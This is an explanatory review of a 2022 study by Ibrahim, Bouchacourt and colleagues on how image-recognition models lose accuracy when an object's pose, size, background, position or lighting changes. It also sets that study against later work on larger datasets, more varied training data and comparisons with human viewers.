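# The limits of vision models under natural variation: the study by Diane Bouchacourt and colleagues

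## What the study tested and how

Image-recognition models learn to name the objects in pictures, but objects of the same kind can look very different from one picture to the next. A bus may stand on its wheels or lie on its side, fill the frame or sit small in one corner. Researchers call such ordinary changes in appearance natural variation, and they use the word "factor" for each property that can change. In 2022, four researchers tested whether the leading vision models of the day still recognized an object when its pose, size, background, position or lighting color changed. After learning a set of classes from objects in a standard appearance, the models correctly named about 83% of new objects, on average, when those objects also had the standard appearance. That figure fell to about 33% when the pose varied. It fell by a little over 20 percentage points when either the background or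 the size varied, by about 6 when the position varied and by about 3 when the lighting color varied.

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) reported the experiments in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* ("SoTA" means "state of the art"). The four authors are Mark Ibrahim, Quentin Garrido, Ari Morcos and Diane Bouchacourt, all of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Garrido also belonged to Université Gustave Eiffel in France. The paper lists Morcos and Bouchacourt as equal contributors. In 2023, they published it under the same title in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with the same findings in the abstract.

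Bouchacourt describes herself as a research scientist at FAIR's Montreal laboratory. dblp's *Diane Bouchacourt*, a list of her computer science publications, includes a 2017 Oxford thesis, several papers on how artificial agents develop their own languages, and many on vision, often written with Ibrahim. She says her research aims to equip today's best models to generalize to natural variations of the world, "a skill they currently crucially lack". She also names two approaches that particularly interest her. Disentanglement tries to store each factor in its own part of a model's internal representation. Equivariance means that the representation changes predictably when a factor changes. (Invariance means that it stays the same.) The 2022 study measures how large the generalization problem is in models that other people had already built, without testing either approach.

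### Earlier tests and newer models

Researchers already knew about the problem. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues published *Strike (with) a Pose*, on how easily neural networks misidentify familiar objects in strange poses. Facebook AI's *Building AI that can understand variation in the world around us* (2021), a post by Ibrahim and Bouchacourt, reproduces one of their examples, in which a network labels a bus as a snowplow. Also in 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of simply rotating or shifting an image. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Engstrom's group found that adding rotated and shifted copies to the training images, the natural remedy, did not fix the problem. Other groups had found similar weaknesses, and *ImageNet-X* (2023), by Badr Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and others, lists background, texture and lighting alongside pose.

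Most of that evidence concerned an older generation of models. Between 2019 and 2022, the field adopted new architectures, new ways of training without human labels, and much larger collections of images. The most notable new model was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on more than 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP did far better than earlier models on robustness benchmarks such as ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the usual biases of image collections. This raised the question of whether scale had also solved the problem of recognizing objects in strange poses.

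Spandan Madan and colleagues had already found CLIP networks brittle to changes in pose and lighting. Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny had tested many models in 2022, but only on the object's orientation and scale. Ibrahim and colleagues tested more broadly, varying five factors separately and in combination, with the same objects and procedure for every model. They also varied the training images to find out how much variation a model needs in training before it can handle more.

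### Seven million images

With computer-generated images, unlike ordinary photographs, researchers can know the exact angle of a chair and turn it by three degrees without changing the rest of the scene. Existing datasets of such images, including dSprites and Shapes3D, varied only a few factors, looked unrealistic or covered few classes, so Ibrahim and colleagues rendered their own.

Bouchacourt and colleagues took 2,700 objects, 50 in each of 54 classes, from 3D Warehouse, Trimble's online library of 3D models. A class is a category such as "bus", and an object, which the paper calls an "instance", is one 3D model in that category. They placed the objects in front of 25 background photographs, five each of sky, water, city, home and grass. The other four factors are numbers that the program can set: the object's pose, size and position, and the hue of the light on it.

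Every factor also has a canonical value, the most common one in the training images. This mimics real photographs, in which chairs, for example, are mostly upright.

The authors then rendered the objects in three ways.

- One factor moves and the other four stay at their canonical values. Each numerical factor takes 101 equally spaced values and the background takes 25, so every object yields 4 × 101 + 25 = 429 images. Over 2,700 objects that comes to roughly 1.1 million.
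- Two factors move together, on a coarser grid of 11 values per numerical factor and 10 backgrounds. The six pairs of numerical factors give 121 images each and the four pairings with background give 110 each, or 1,166 per object and about 3.1 million in total.
- All five factors move at once. The full grid has 11⁴ × 10 = 146,410 combinations for each object, nearly 400 million images for the whole set, so the authors drew 1,000 combinations per object at random. That adds 2.7 million.

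The main results come from changing one factor at a time, because a drop in accuracy can be attributed to a factor only when the others stay fixed.

### The eleven models

The authors used eleven models with published weights and trained none from scratch. Each had already been through pretraining, the first, large training run before a model is adapted to a particular task. Many scored above 80% on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification.

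| Model | Architecture | Pretraining method | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (two versions) | Convolutional network | Supervised | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k |
| ViT (two versions) | Vision transformer | Supervised | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k |
| MLP-Mixer (two versions) | Multilayer perceptrons | Supervised | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, by comparing images | ImageNet-1k |
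| iBot (two versions) | Vision transformer | Self-supervised, by matching representations | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k |
| MAE | Vision transformer | Self-supervised, by reconstructing images | ImageNet-1k |
| CLIP | Image encoder with a text encoder | Matching images to texts | Over 400 million image-text pairs |

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on each of the others. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but combines their information with simpler layers.

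Supervised training uses labels that people have attached to the images. Self-supervised training needs no labels, because it makes a task out of the images themselves. SimCLR learns to represent two altered copies of one photograph alike and different photographs differently. MAE, the masked autoencoder, hides part of an image and learns to fill in the missing pixels. iBot also hides patches of the image, but it learns to match a second network's representation of them instead of reconstructing the pixels. CLIP learns which text belongs with which image.

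ImageNet-1k has about 1.2 million photographs and ImageNet-21k about 14 million. The study tests whether more data helps mainly by comparing four models that come in both an ImageNet-1k and an ImageNet-21k version. This comparison is slightly imperfect because the two versions of ResNet-50 differ in more than the number of photographs. The smaller-data version came from one group's improved training recipe and the larger-data version from another group's release.

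### Teaching the classes, then changing the object

Of these models, only CLIP could classify images into the 54 classes without further training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models in two common ways. In linear evaluation, the pretrained weights stay fixed and only a simple classifier learns to predict the class from the model's representation of an image. This shows what the pretrained representation already contains. In finetuning, training continues on all of the model's weights, so the representation can change to suit the new task.

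For the main test, the training images showed objects only at canonical values. Each run lasted 10,000 steps. The authors tried six learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step) and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on canonical validation images, so the choice did not favor models that could handle variation. A developer with only typical pictures for validation would be in the same position.

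After training, the model classified held-out objects, such as new buses, that belonged to classes it had learned but did not appear in its training images. It classified them first at canonical values and then with one factor varying.

CLIP also allows a third procedure, zero-shot classification, which involves no training on the task. The program turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a bus", and CLIP picks the phrase whose representation is closest to that of the image. Bouchacourt and colleagues ran this on the standard CLIP and on a second version trained on 2 billion images from the LAION collection. Training a model for 10,000 steps on upright objects might reduce its ability to recognize tilted ones, and zero-shot classification rules out that explanation for its errors. The drawback is low baseline accuracy, since the two versions named only 30% and 32% of the objects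 correctly even at canonical values. Other wordings of the phrase did no better.

### Reading the gap

The study's central measure is the gap, in percentage points:

gap = accuracy on held-out objects when a factor varies − accuracy on held-out objects at canonical values

A negative gap means that the model does worse when the factor varies. For example, after finetuning, the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k correctly classifies 84.4% of held-out objects at canonical values. Its pose gap is −46.95, so its accuracy drops to about 37.5% when pose varies. Its lighting color gap is −0.19, so changing the color of the light has almost no effect on its accuracy.

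Subtracting the canonical score keeps a generally weak model from seeming fragile for that reason alone, but it can also make such a model seem more robust than it is, because it has less accuracy to lose. Under linear evaluation, MAE has a pose gap of only −13.8, by far the smallest of the eleven, but its canonical accuracy is 21.1%, so it loses about two thirds of its correct answers when pose varies. The ViT with ImageNet-21k pretraining has a gap of −39.9 under the same procedure and loses about half. Comparing gaps is safest between models with similar canonical scores, which most of them have after finetuning.

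The paper does not give the number of held-out objects, but most of the canonical accuracies in its appendix are multiples of 1/54 (77.78%, for instance, is 42 out of 54), which suggests one held-out object per class. If so, one more or one fewer correct object changes the canonical score by almost two points, and the standard error on a score near 83% is about five points. That error is too small to explain a pose gap of 50 points, but it could explain a difference of two or three points between two models.

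### Limits of the design

The images show rendered objects pasted in front of photographs. This makes the control possible, but it is also the main reason for caution about the exact numbers. A pasted object may not match the light or perspective of the scene behind it, and the pretrained models had learned mostly from real photographs. Poor rendering alone can't explain the gaps, though, because the canonical images are also composites and the finetuned models did well on them.

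Ibrahim and colleagues say they chose the canonical values arbitrarily and then kept them fixed, so a different standard pose might have given a larger or smaller gap. The gap also depends on the range of variation. The 101 values are evenly spaced, so an extreme value counts as much as a mild one, whereas most real pictures of a chair show it more or less upright. A pose gap of −47 therefore does not estimate how often a model would fail on everyday photographs. The dataset also describes pose with a single number, which cannot cover every way of turning an object in three dimensions.

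The study did not test people on the same images. In their post for Facebook AI, Ibrahim and Bouchacourt wrote that a human would know instantly whether an object coming down the road was a snowplow or a school bus on its side. That is surely true of buses, but it is less clear for all 2,700 objects, because anyone may struggle to recognize an object that is very small or has its most distinctive side turned away. Without human scores, the study cannot show how much of each gap would also appear in people's results.

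## The case that larger models and datasets left the gap open

Averaged over the eleven models in the 2022 study, only two of the five gaps are small. All five should be small if newer methods and larger datasets had taught models to handle natural variation.

| What changes | Gap after linear evaluation | Gap after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | −42.0 | −50.0 |
| Background | −26.2 | −22.1 |
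| Size | −22.7 | −20.2 |
| Position | −5.8 | −6.4 |
| Lighting color | −2.1 | −3.2 |

The models handled changes in position well. After finetuning, they classified about 83% of new objects correctly at canonical values and about 76% when the objects moved around the frame. Changing the color of the light had an even smaller effect. Pose caused the largest gap in all eleven models, under both procedures. The finetuned pose gaps ranged from −46.4 to −56.4, so choosing a different model from the set would not have avoided the problem.

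Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the difference between factors comes from augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. Shifting a picture sideways imitates a change of position, and tinting it imitates colored light, but no such alteration can reveal the far side of a chair, as a change of pose can. The authors group background and size with pose because changing either one requires separating the object from the scene behind it.

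They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by pretraining the same model with and without augmentation. Another possible explanation is that the 101 steps of position are a less severe test than the 101 steps of pose.

### Architecture and training method

Changing the architecture made little difference. Among the three models trained with labels on ImageNet-1k, the finetuned pose gap was −46.6 for the vision transformer, −50.6 for ResNet-50 and −51.1 for MLP-Mixer. The position gap was larger for ResNet-50 (−6.7) than for the transformer (−3.3), even though ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it should find a bus in the corner as easily as one in the center and might be expected to do best on position.

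The study found no evidence that self-supervised pretraining makes models more robust, as some earlier papers had suggested. iBot and the supervised ViT are both vision transformers. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, iBot's average gap over the five factors was −22.3 after finetuning, against −16.6 for the ViT. With ImageNet-21k, the figures were −17.1 and −15.6. SimCLR, which uses a ResNet-50, had an average gap of −24.0, against −20.1 for the supervised ResNet-50 with the same amount of data. The self-supervised model did worse in all three pairs, but the differences are small compared with a pose gap of 50 points.

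MAE is the exception, with a background gap of −44.7 after finetuning, compared with an average of −19.8 for the other ten models. (The paper gives −19.4 for the others, which matches their average over all five factors.) MAE was also unusually sensitive to position, at −17.7, and to lighting color, at −14.6. Its pose gap of −50.5 was typical of the models tested.

Since the other vision transformers did not share this weakness, Ibrahim and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. To fill in missing pixels, a model has to keep track of the background and the light, which a classifier would do better to ignore. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single model, which also had the lowest canonical accuracy after finetuning (73.3%).

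### The effect of finetuning

The paper also concludes that finetuning improves accuracy on typical images at the cost of generalization. The average gap widened from −19.75 under linear evaluation to −20.37 after finetuning, but MAE accounts for all of that change. Its average gap under linear evaluation was −7.2 because its canonical accuracy was only 21%. Finetuning raised that accuracy to 73%, and the gap grew to −30.5.

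Without MAE, the average gap narrows from −21.0 to −19.4. The background gap shrinks from −27.7 to −19.8 and the size gap from −24.3 to −19.7. Finetuning narrows the average gap in eight of the eleven models.

The pose gap, by contrast, widened after finetuning whether or not MAE is included, and it widened in ten of the eleven models. Average accuracy on varied poses still rose slightly, from 30.2% to 32.7%, but canonical accuracy rose by more than 10 points, so most of the gain from finetuning did not carry over to unusual poses. That is a limitation, though the paper's phrase "hurt robustness" is too strong for most of the models, because accuracy on varied poses fell in only three of them. The largest drop was in the ImageNet-1k ResNet-50, from 35.1% to 30.3%.

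The same caution applies to the claim that supervised models gain far more robustness from finetuning than self-supervised ones. Without MAE, the average gap narrowed by 2.8 points for the self-supervised models and by 1.2 for the supervised ones. The claim therefore depends on MAE, though three self-supervised models are too few to establish the opposite.

### CLIP with five times the data

CLIP is the obvious place to look for an effect of scale, because it learned from more than 300 times as many images as the ImageNet-1k models. Its pose gap after finetuning was −50.8, almost exactly the average. (Within the smaller range of ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, more data did help somewhat.)

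The zero-shot test compares two versions of CLIP, one trained on 400 million images and the other on 2 billion. When pose varied, the first version's score fell from 30.1% at canonical values to 16.0%, and the second's fell from 31.9% to 15.9%. The scores were also close when size varied, at 18.4% for the first version and 18.2% for the second. The second version did somewhat better when the background varied (26.8% against 23.6%) or the lighting color did (31.9% against 28.3%).

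Both starting accuracies are very low, though far above the roughly 2% expected from guessing among 54 classes. Perhaps the class names matched CLIP's vocabulary poorly, or the rendered objects looked unlike its training images. We can learn little about whether more data helps with pose from objects that CLIP cannot name even when they are upright.

The low baseline also makes the zero-shot gaps look small. The paper describes them as comparable to those of the other models, but they are much smaller in percentage points, at −14.1 and −16.0, compared with about −50 after finetuning. The proportional losses are closer, as each zero-shot version lost about half of its correct answers and the finetuned CLIP lost about three fifths.

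The two versions were also trained on different image collections, so the number of images was not the only difference. The test shows no sign that five times the data helped with pose, but this is weak evidence that more data could not help.

### Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images

The best evidence against this section's case comes from Abbas and Deny (2022), whose *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* appeared three months before the study. They tested 38 networks on 17 objects rotated through a full circle. They chose objects that a standard ResNet-50 recognized more than 90% of the time when upright, which avoids the low baseline of the CLIP test. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29.5 points in unusual poses. As in the later study, architecture and training method made little difference.

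The amount of data mattered, but data alone was not enough. The best network, a version of Noisy Student with 480 million parameters, was trained on 300 million images, and its accuracy dropped by only 14.5 points. A network with 66 million parameters, trained by the same method on the same images, did no better than many networks trained on much smaller datasets. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat Noisy Student.

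Of the eleven models Ibrahim and colleagues tested, only CLIP was trained on more than 14 million images, and it learned from captions rather than class labels. Their results therefore cannot rule out that a large supervised network would have had a much smaller pose gap.

A gap remained even in Noisy Student. Its accuracy fell to about 75% when Abbas and Deny combined rotation about three axes with changes in size. Some of its mistakes seemed excusable to them, such as misidentifying a hammerhead shark whose head was out of sight, but others did not, such as mistaking a tank on its side for a shield. They relied on their own judgment and did not test people, although later researchers did.

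Their results on rotation are roughly what the augmentation hypothesis predicts. Noisy Student's developers had rotated and sheared its training images, and the network handled rotations of a whole picture very well. It did less well when only the object turned and the background stayed upright, and worse still when the object turned in depth.

On real video frames of household objects, the average drop was only 5.2 points, and four networks trained on very large datasets had almost no drop. The people who filmed these videos walked around each object, so they probably captured few of the most unusual views. Scale may therefore have closed more of the gap for everyday pictures than for rendered images.

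### More realistic images

Ibrahim, Bouchacourt and Morcos also worked on *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with better graphics. It used the Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, to render several new datasets. One of them, *PUG: ImageNet*, has 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes and changes one factor at a time. Models that can already recognize those classes can be tested on it without further training.

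The dataset allows some direct comparisons of training size. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly. "Turned" means the object rotated about its vertical axis, and "tipped" means it pitched forward or back.

| Model | Pretraining images | ImageNet photographs | Turned | Tipped | Size | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1.2 million | 82.3 | 45.1 | 26.7 | 39.7 | 32.8 |
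| BiT, a similar network | 300 million | 80.3 | 42.1 | 23.6 | 37.3 | 20.5 |
| CLIP, smaller network | 400 million | 62.9 | 41.6 | 23.8 | 40.1 | 24.4 |
| CLIP, smaller network | 2 billion | 66.6 | 43.8 | 24.8 | 42.2 | 26.0 |
| CLIP, larger network | 400 million | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 50.6 | 33.0 |
| CLIP, larger network | 2 billion | 75.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 46.8 | 30.8 |

More data gave no consistent benefit. BiT used the same 300 million images as Noisy Student, yet it did worse than ResNet-101 on all ten measures in the dataset. With 2 billion images instead of 400 million, the smaller CLIP network improved on nine of the ten measures and the larger one got worse on nine. A larger network did help. With 400 million images, the larger CLIP was about 10 points better than the smaller one on both turned objects and ordinary photographs.

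Bordes and colleagues then checked whether accuracy on ImageNet predicts robustness and found no statistically significant relationship for any factor. In one of their examples, a ViT scored 84.3% on ImageNet and a Swin transformer scored 83.6%, but the ViT did worse on every factor. With tipped objects, the ViT scored 21.8% and the Swin 35.3%.

However, the statistical test is weak. The reported p-values imply that it used about nine models, and with so few, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.67 to be statistically significant. The correlation for a rolled camera was 0.61 and several others were around 0.5, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

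The scores also combine the effect of each factor with the effect of using rendered images at all. To separate the two, Bouchacourt and colleagues checked each class and found that ResNet-101 recognized at least one image in 148 of the 151 classes. Recognizing a single image in a class is weak evidence that the changed factor caused the remaining errors.

Colored light shows the difficulty most clearly. No model in the main comparison reached 20% accuracy when the light changed, although the 2022 study had found almost no effect. Some of the drop may come from the setting, because *PUG* tested colored light in an opera house and most of the other factors against a plain salt flat.

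### Unstable viewpoints

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, took a different approach. They looked for the views at which a model's own representation changes abruptly, in nine widely used pretrained models. For a view *v*, they defined

instability(*v*) = the average of *d*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*u*)) over the nearby views *u*,

where *f* is the model's representation of the image and *d* is the cosine distance between two representations. They labeled the top 3% of views unstable and then divided these into two kinds. In an accidental view, the camera angle hides the object's shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on. The rest are views that are probably rare in the training data.

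With a linear classifier on rendered household objects, accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower for rare views than for stable ones. DINOv2 is similar in size to DINO and learned from about a hundred times as many images, but its accuracy fell further, from 95.3% to 76.4%, compared with 92.4% to 78.4% for DINO. On real video frames the results varied much more. DINOv2 dropped by 15 points, while SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with 878 million parameters, fell only from 99.85% to 99.10%.

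These drops don't estimate the pose gap, because Michalkiewicz and colleagues selected the views where each model was least stable. The views that counted as rare also usually differed between models, so each model was tested on a different set. Accidental views caused even larger drops, but people may also fail to recognize a painting from its edge.

### From recognition to reasoning

Bouchacourt also coauthored *UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024), a broader study of scale. The researchers compared 59 vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, on more than 50 benchmarks and concluded that visual reasoning needs more than scaling. Where scale fell short, they found more promise in better data and in training objectives designed for the task.

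Two papers from 2026 support this for reasoning but point the other way for recognition. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models and datasets did not by themselves produce skills such as counting or judging spatial relations, which involve details people seldom state in captions. It also notes that scaling has succeeded in recognition. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For about 31% of the pairings of a question with a model series, accuracy averaged across the tested sizes was below 20%. For most groups of object-identification questions, however, the fitted curves implied that error would fall close to zero with unlimited scale. Those questions came from high-resolution benchmarks that do not systematically vary an object's pose.

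## The case that more varied data can close the gap

A larger collection of photographs is not always more varied. A million more pictures of upright chairs would show little about how a chair looks on its side. Scale may have only a weak effect on the gap because models have had plenty of images but too few unusual views. Some of the evidence for this comes from Bouchacourt and her coauthors.

### Where invariance comes from

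A year before the robustness study, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared three possible sources of invariance: a network's architecture, the augmentation of its training images, and the images themselves. They shifted, zoomed, rotated or recolored photographs and measured how far a network's representation moved:

invariance = (*b* − *d*) / *b*

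Here *d* is the cosine distance between the representations of an image and its altered copy, and *b* is the typical distance between two unrelated images. The score is 1 when the alteration doesn't change the representation, and 0 when the altered copy is as far from the original as an unrelated image typically is.

Bouchacourt and colleagues compared untrained networks with networks trained on ImageNet, with and without augmentation. Training made both a ResNet and a vision transformer more invariant to shifts and color changes, but less invariant to rotation. Standard augmentation added a little more invariance to shifts and almost none to zooming. Architecture mattered little. The researchers then looked for the alterations that best explain how ImageNet photographs of the same class differ. They found that training had increased invariance to those alterations and reduced it to others.

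So a network seems to learn to ignore whatever varies within a class in its training images. The evidence is indirect, because comparing trained and untrained networks shows the effect of training on ImageNet as a whole, not the effect of training on more varied images. The alterations also changed only flat pictures, and none rotated an object in depth. The result also fits poorly with the researchers' later suggestion that augmentation explains why models handle changes of position well, since in the 2021 study augmentation added only slightly to what training had already achieved.

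*ImageNet-X* offers some support from real photographs. Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed. They marked pose and background for about 80% of the images, and models did comparatively well on both. Unusual textures, partly hidden objects and unusual subcategories, such as rare breeds, were about twice as common among a vision transformer's errors as among all the images. We would expect this pattern if models learn to handle the variation they encounter most often. However, annotators marked even small changes of pose and counted a change of location as a change of pose, so the result is little evidence of how well models would recognize a bus on its side.

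Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and their coauthors recommended that researchers collect more diverse data and improve augmentation, and focus less on architecture and training method. In their comparison, models with larger training sets were more accurate across the factors, while techniques designed for robustness made no significant difference. Taori, Dave and colleagues had tested 204 models under 213 conditions for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), and similarly found that larger and more diverse datasets were the main thing that helped, though they were far from closing the gaps.

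Augmentation can also have side effects. *ImageNet-X* reports that training ResNet-50s with stronger color changes made them more robust to unusual colors but less robust to unusual poses.

### Twelve times as many photographs

ImageNet-21k is larger and more varied than ImageNet-1k, with about 12 times as many photographs and many more classes. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the models pretrained on it as "substantially more robust". The table gives the average gap over the five factors for the four models that come in both versions.

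| Model | Linear, 1k | Linear, 21k | Finetuned, 1k | Finetuned, 21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | −24.2 | −19.5 | −22.1 | −17.2 |
| ResNet-50 | −20.8 | −15.0 | −20.1 | −20.4 |
| ViT | −20.6 | −19.0 | −16.6 | −15.6 |
| iBot | −23.6 | −24.6 | −22.3 | −17.1 |
| Average | −22.3 | −19.5 | −20.3 | −17.6 |

The average improvement is a little under 3 points with either procedure, and one pair gets slightly worse with each, so "substantially" seems too strong. The finetuned ResNet-50 did worse with more data because its background gap grew from −18.4 to −29.9, which may reflect the different training recipes used for its two versions.

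For pose, the average gap after finetuning narrowed from −50.4 to −47.7. At that rate, another twelvefold increase would narrow the gap by less than 3 points. Accuracy on varied poses rose by somewhat more than the gap narrowed, from 32.3% to 37.6%, because the models also improved on upright objects.

### Variation in every object

Nobody knows exactly how much ImageNet-21k varies in pose. To test variation directly, Ibrahim and colleagues kept the pretraining the same and changed the images they used to teach the 54 classes. In their first experiment, some images of every training object had one factor changed from its canonical value. They raised the share of such images from 5% to 95% and then tested the models on new objects.

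All five gaps shrank as the share of varied images rose. The gaps for pose and size shrank more slowly than the others and were still large when half of the images varied. That is probably more variation than ordinary photographs contain, though with a larger set of objects, a smaller share of unusual views might be enough.

### Variation in only some objects

In the second experiment, some training objects varied and the rest appeared only at their canonical values. The percentage is now the share of objects that varied. This is harder because the model has to apply what it learned from the varying objects to others in the same class.

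The table shows the percentage of new objects that the finetuned ViT with ImageNet-21k pretraining classified correctly, with separate training runs for pose and position.

| Training objects that vary | Varied pose | Canonical, pose runs | Varied position | Canonical, position runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5 | 84.4 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| 5% | 39.8 | 88.9 | 45.8 | 87.0 |
| 25% | 61.4 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 88.9 |
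| 50% | 68.4 | 83.3 | 75.5 | 81.5 |
| 75% | 71.5 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 70.7 | 81.9 | 87.0 |

When just 5% of the objects moved around the frame in training, accuracy on moved objects fell from 81.7% to 45.8%, and it returned to its starting level only when 95% of the objects moved. Lighting color followed the same pattern, and accuracy fell from 84.3% to 52.5% when the color varied for 5% of the objects. Ibrahim and colleagues call this overfitting. A likely reason is that the model was trained on off-center views of only a few objects and learned those objects instead of the class.

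Accuracy on varied poses started much lower, and here variation clearly helped. The ViT's accuracy almost doubled as the share of varying objects rose from 0% to 95%, with most of the gain coming by 25%. The other models behaved similarly. Averaged over all eleven models, accuracy on varied poses was 32.7% with no varying objects, 35.5% with 5%, 63.8% with 50% and 68.7% with 95%. This is the study's strongest evidence for the value of varied data, and the gain is far larger than that from changing the architecture or the pretraining set.

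The change in the gap overstates the improvement, because part of it came from lower accuracy on upright objects. Between 5% and 95%, the ViT's pose gap went from −49.1 to +3.0, while its accuracy on upright objects fell from 88.9% to 70.7%. That fall accounts for about a third of the 52-point change. At 95%, the model was still about 11 points less accurate on varied poses than it had originally been on upright ones.

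The loss of upright accuracy may be avoidable. As the share of varying objects rose from 5% to 95%, upright accuracy fell in ten of the eleven models, but the ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21k pretraining scored 85.2% at both levels while its accuracy on varied poses rose from 37.5% to 73.1%. With so few held-out objects, this one model does not prove much. More pretraining data also seemed to help. With 95% of objects varying, the four ImageNet-21k models averaged 73.6% on varied poses, against 67.5% for their ImageNet-1k counterparts.

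### Effects on other factors

Variation in one factor also improved accuracy on others, though probably by less than the largest improvements reported in the paper. Ibrahim and colleagues report improvements of up to 48%, based on the slopes of lines fitted to each gap as the share of varying objects rose. When half of the objects varied in one factor, the gaps for the other factors changed by only 1 to 3 points on average.

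Most of that narrowing looks like recovery from overfitting. For example, when pose varied during finetuning, the slope for the position gap was 0.44, which is a drop of about 40 points between 5% and 95%. The gap was only about 6 points before anyone added variation, so it must have grown before it shrank.

Robustness to pose improved least when a single other factor varied and most when all five factors varied at once. This suggests that collecting images with many kinds of variation may work better than fixing one weakness at a time.

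### Variety without more images

Adding varying objects to a training set can change both the variety of the images and their number. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two. They took pairs of properties, such as color and shape, and gave each property *n* possible values, making *n*² combinations. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on only *k* combinations for each value and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on new combinations improved when the training data included more values and more combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations.

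They also found a possible reason. With enough variety, the network's representations became roughly additive, so that the representation of a red square was close to a "red" part plus a "square" part. If *r* stands for the representation, it follows that

*r*(blue circle) = *r*(blue square) + *r*(red circle) − *r*(red square).

A network with this structure can place a blue circle correctly without having trained on one. Uselis and colleagues proved that, given this structure, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the others.

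The structure appeared only with highly varied training data. The pretrained DINO and CLIP models tested did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. Even web-scale data may not be varied enough. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of a noun with an adjective never occurred. The tests also used simple or rendered images, and the best version of each network was chosen by its score on the test set, so the results show what variety can do under favorable conditions.

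### People and models on rotated objects

In a 2024 study, one model recognized rotated objects about as well as people did, as we would expect if the right data can close the pose gap. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested 24 people, five vision networks and seven vision-language models on 147 images of 51 objects. The objects were 3D models with no background, and 96 of the images showed them rotated. For each image, the person or model chose between the correct name and one wrong name, so guessing would score 50%.

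| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

SWAG's 3.6 billion training images did not bring it close to people. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%.

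The researchers chose the images in a way that made the test harder for networks. They showed 180 random rotations of each object to Noisy Student, the best network in Abbas and Deny's earlier study. For most objects, they picked one rotated view that it recognized and one that it did not. They also took the wrong names used in the test from its guesses. Networks tend to make the same mistakes, and the five vision networks scored only 54.2% on the views that Noisy Student had failed to recognize. But they scored 80.0% on the other rotated views, where people were almost perfect, so the selection explains only part of the gap between networks and people.

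People did much better when they had more time. In the timed tests, a flickering pattern replaced the image after 40 or 150 milliseconds to interrupt their processing of it. At 40 milliseconds, people did about as well on rotated objects as the vision networks, though they made different mistakes. With no time limit, they took about two seconds on average. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people need the extra time for further processing, perhaps by passing information back and forth within the visual system or by moving their eyes over the object. The vision networks process each image in a single pass and cannot use extra time. If this difference explains the gap, better training images might not be enough to close it.

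Nobody outside Google knows for sure why Gemini did so well. It may have trained on more images, or on more images of rotated objects, which would support the case for varied data. It may also have reinterpreted the picture using the two names it was offered. A person who cannot identify a rotated stretcher might recognize it after reading the word "stretcher", and a vision-language model might do something similar. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the same names and did worse than the average vision network. Gemini may also have already trained on these objects, since the 3D models were available online.

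### Models from 2025 and 2026

All of those vision-language models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not show what current models can do. More recent tests suggest considerable progress but measure somewhat different abilities.

ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, is the benchmark closest to ordinary recognition. Siméoni and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that a linear classifier on their new model scored 79.0% on it, up from 66.4% for DINOv2. Two models that learned from images and text, PEcore and SigLIP 2, scored 80.2% and 78.6%. On standard ImageNet photographs, DINOv2 scored 87.3% and DINOv3 88.4%, so the difference between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores shrank from about 21 points to 9. DINOv3 is also a much larger network, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement came from better data. ObjectNet also changes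 several factors at once, so this difference cannot be compared directly with a gap caused by pose alone.

*ORIC* (2025) found that leading vision-language models still struggled to recognize objects that were out of place in their surroundings.

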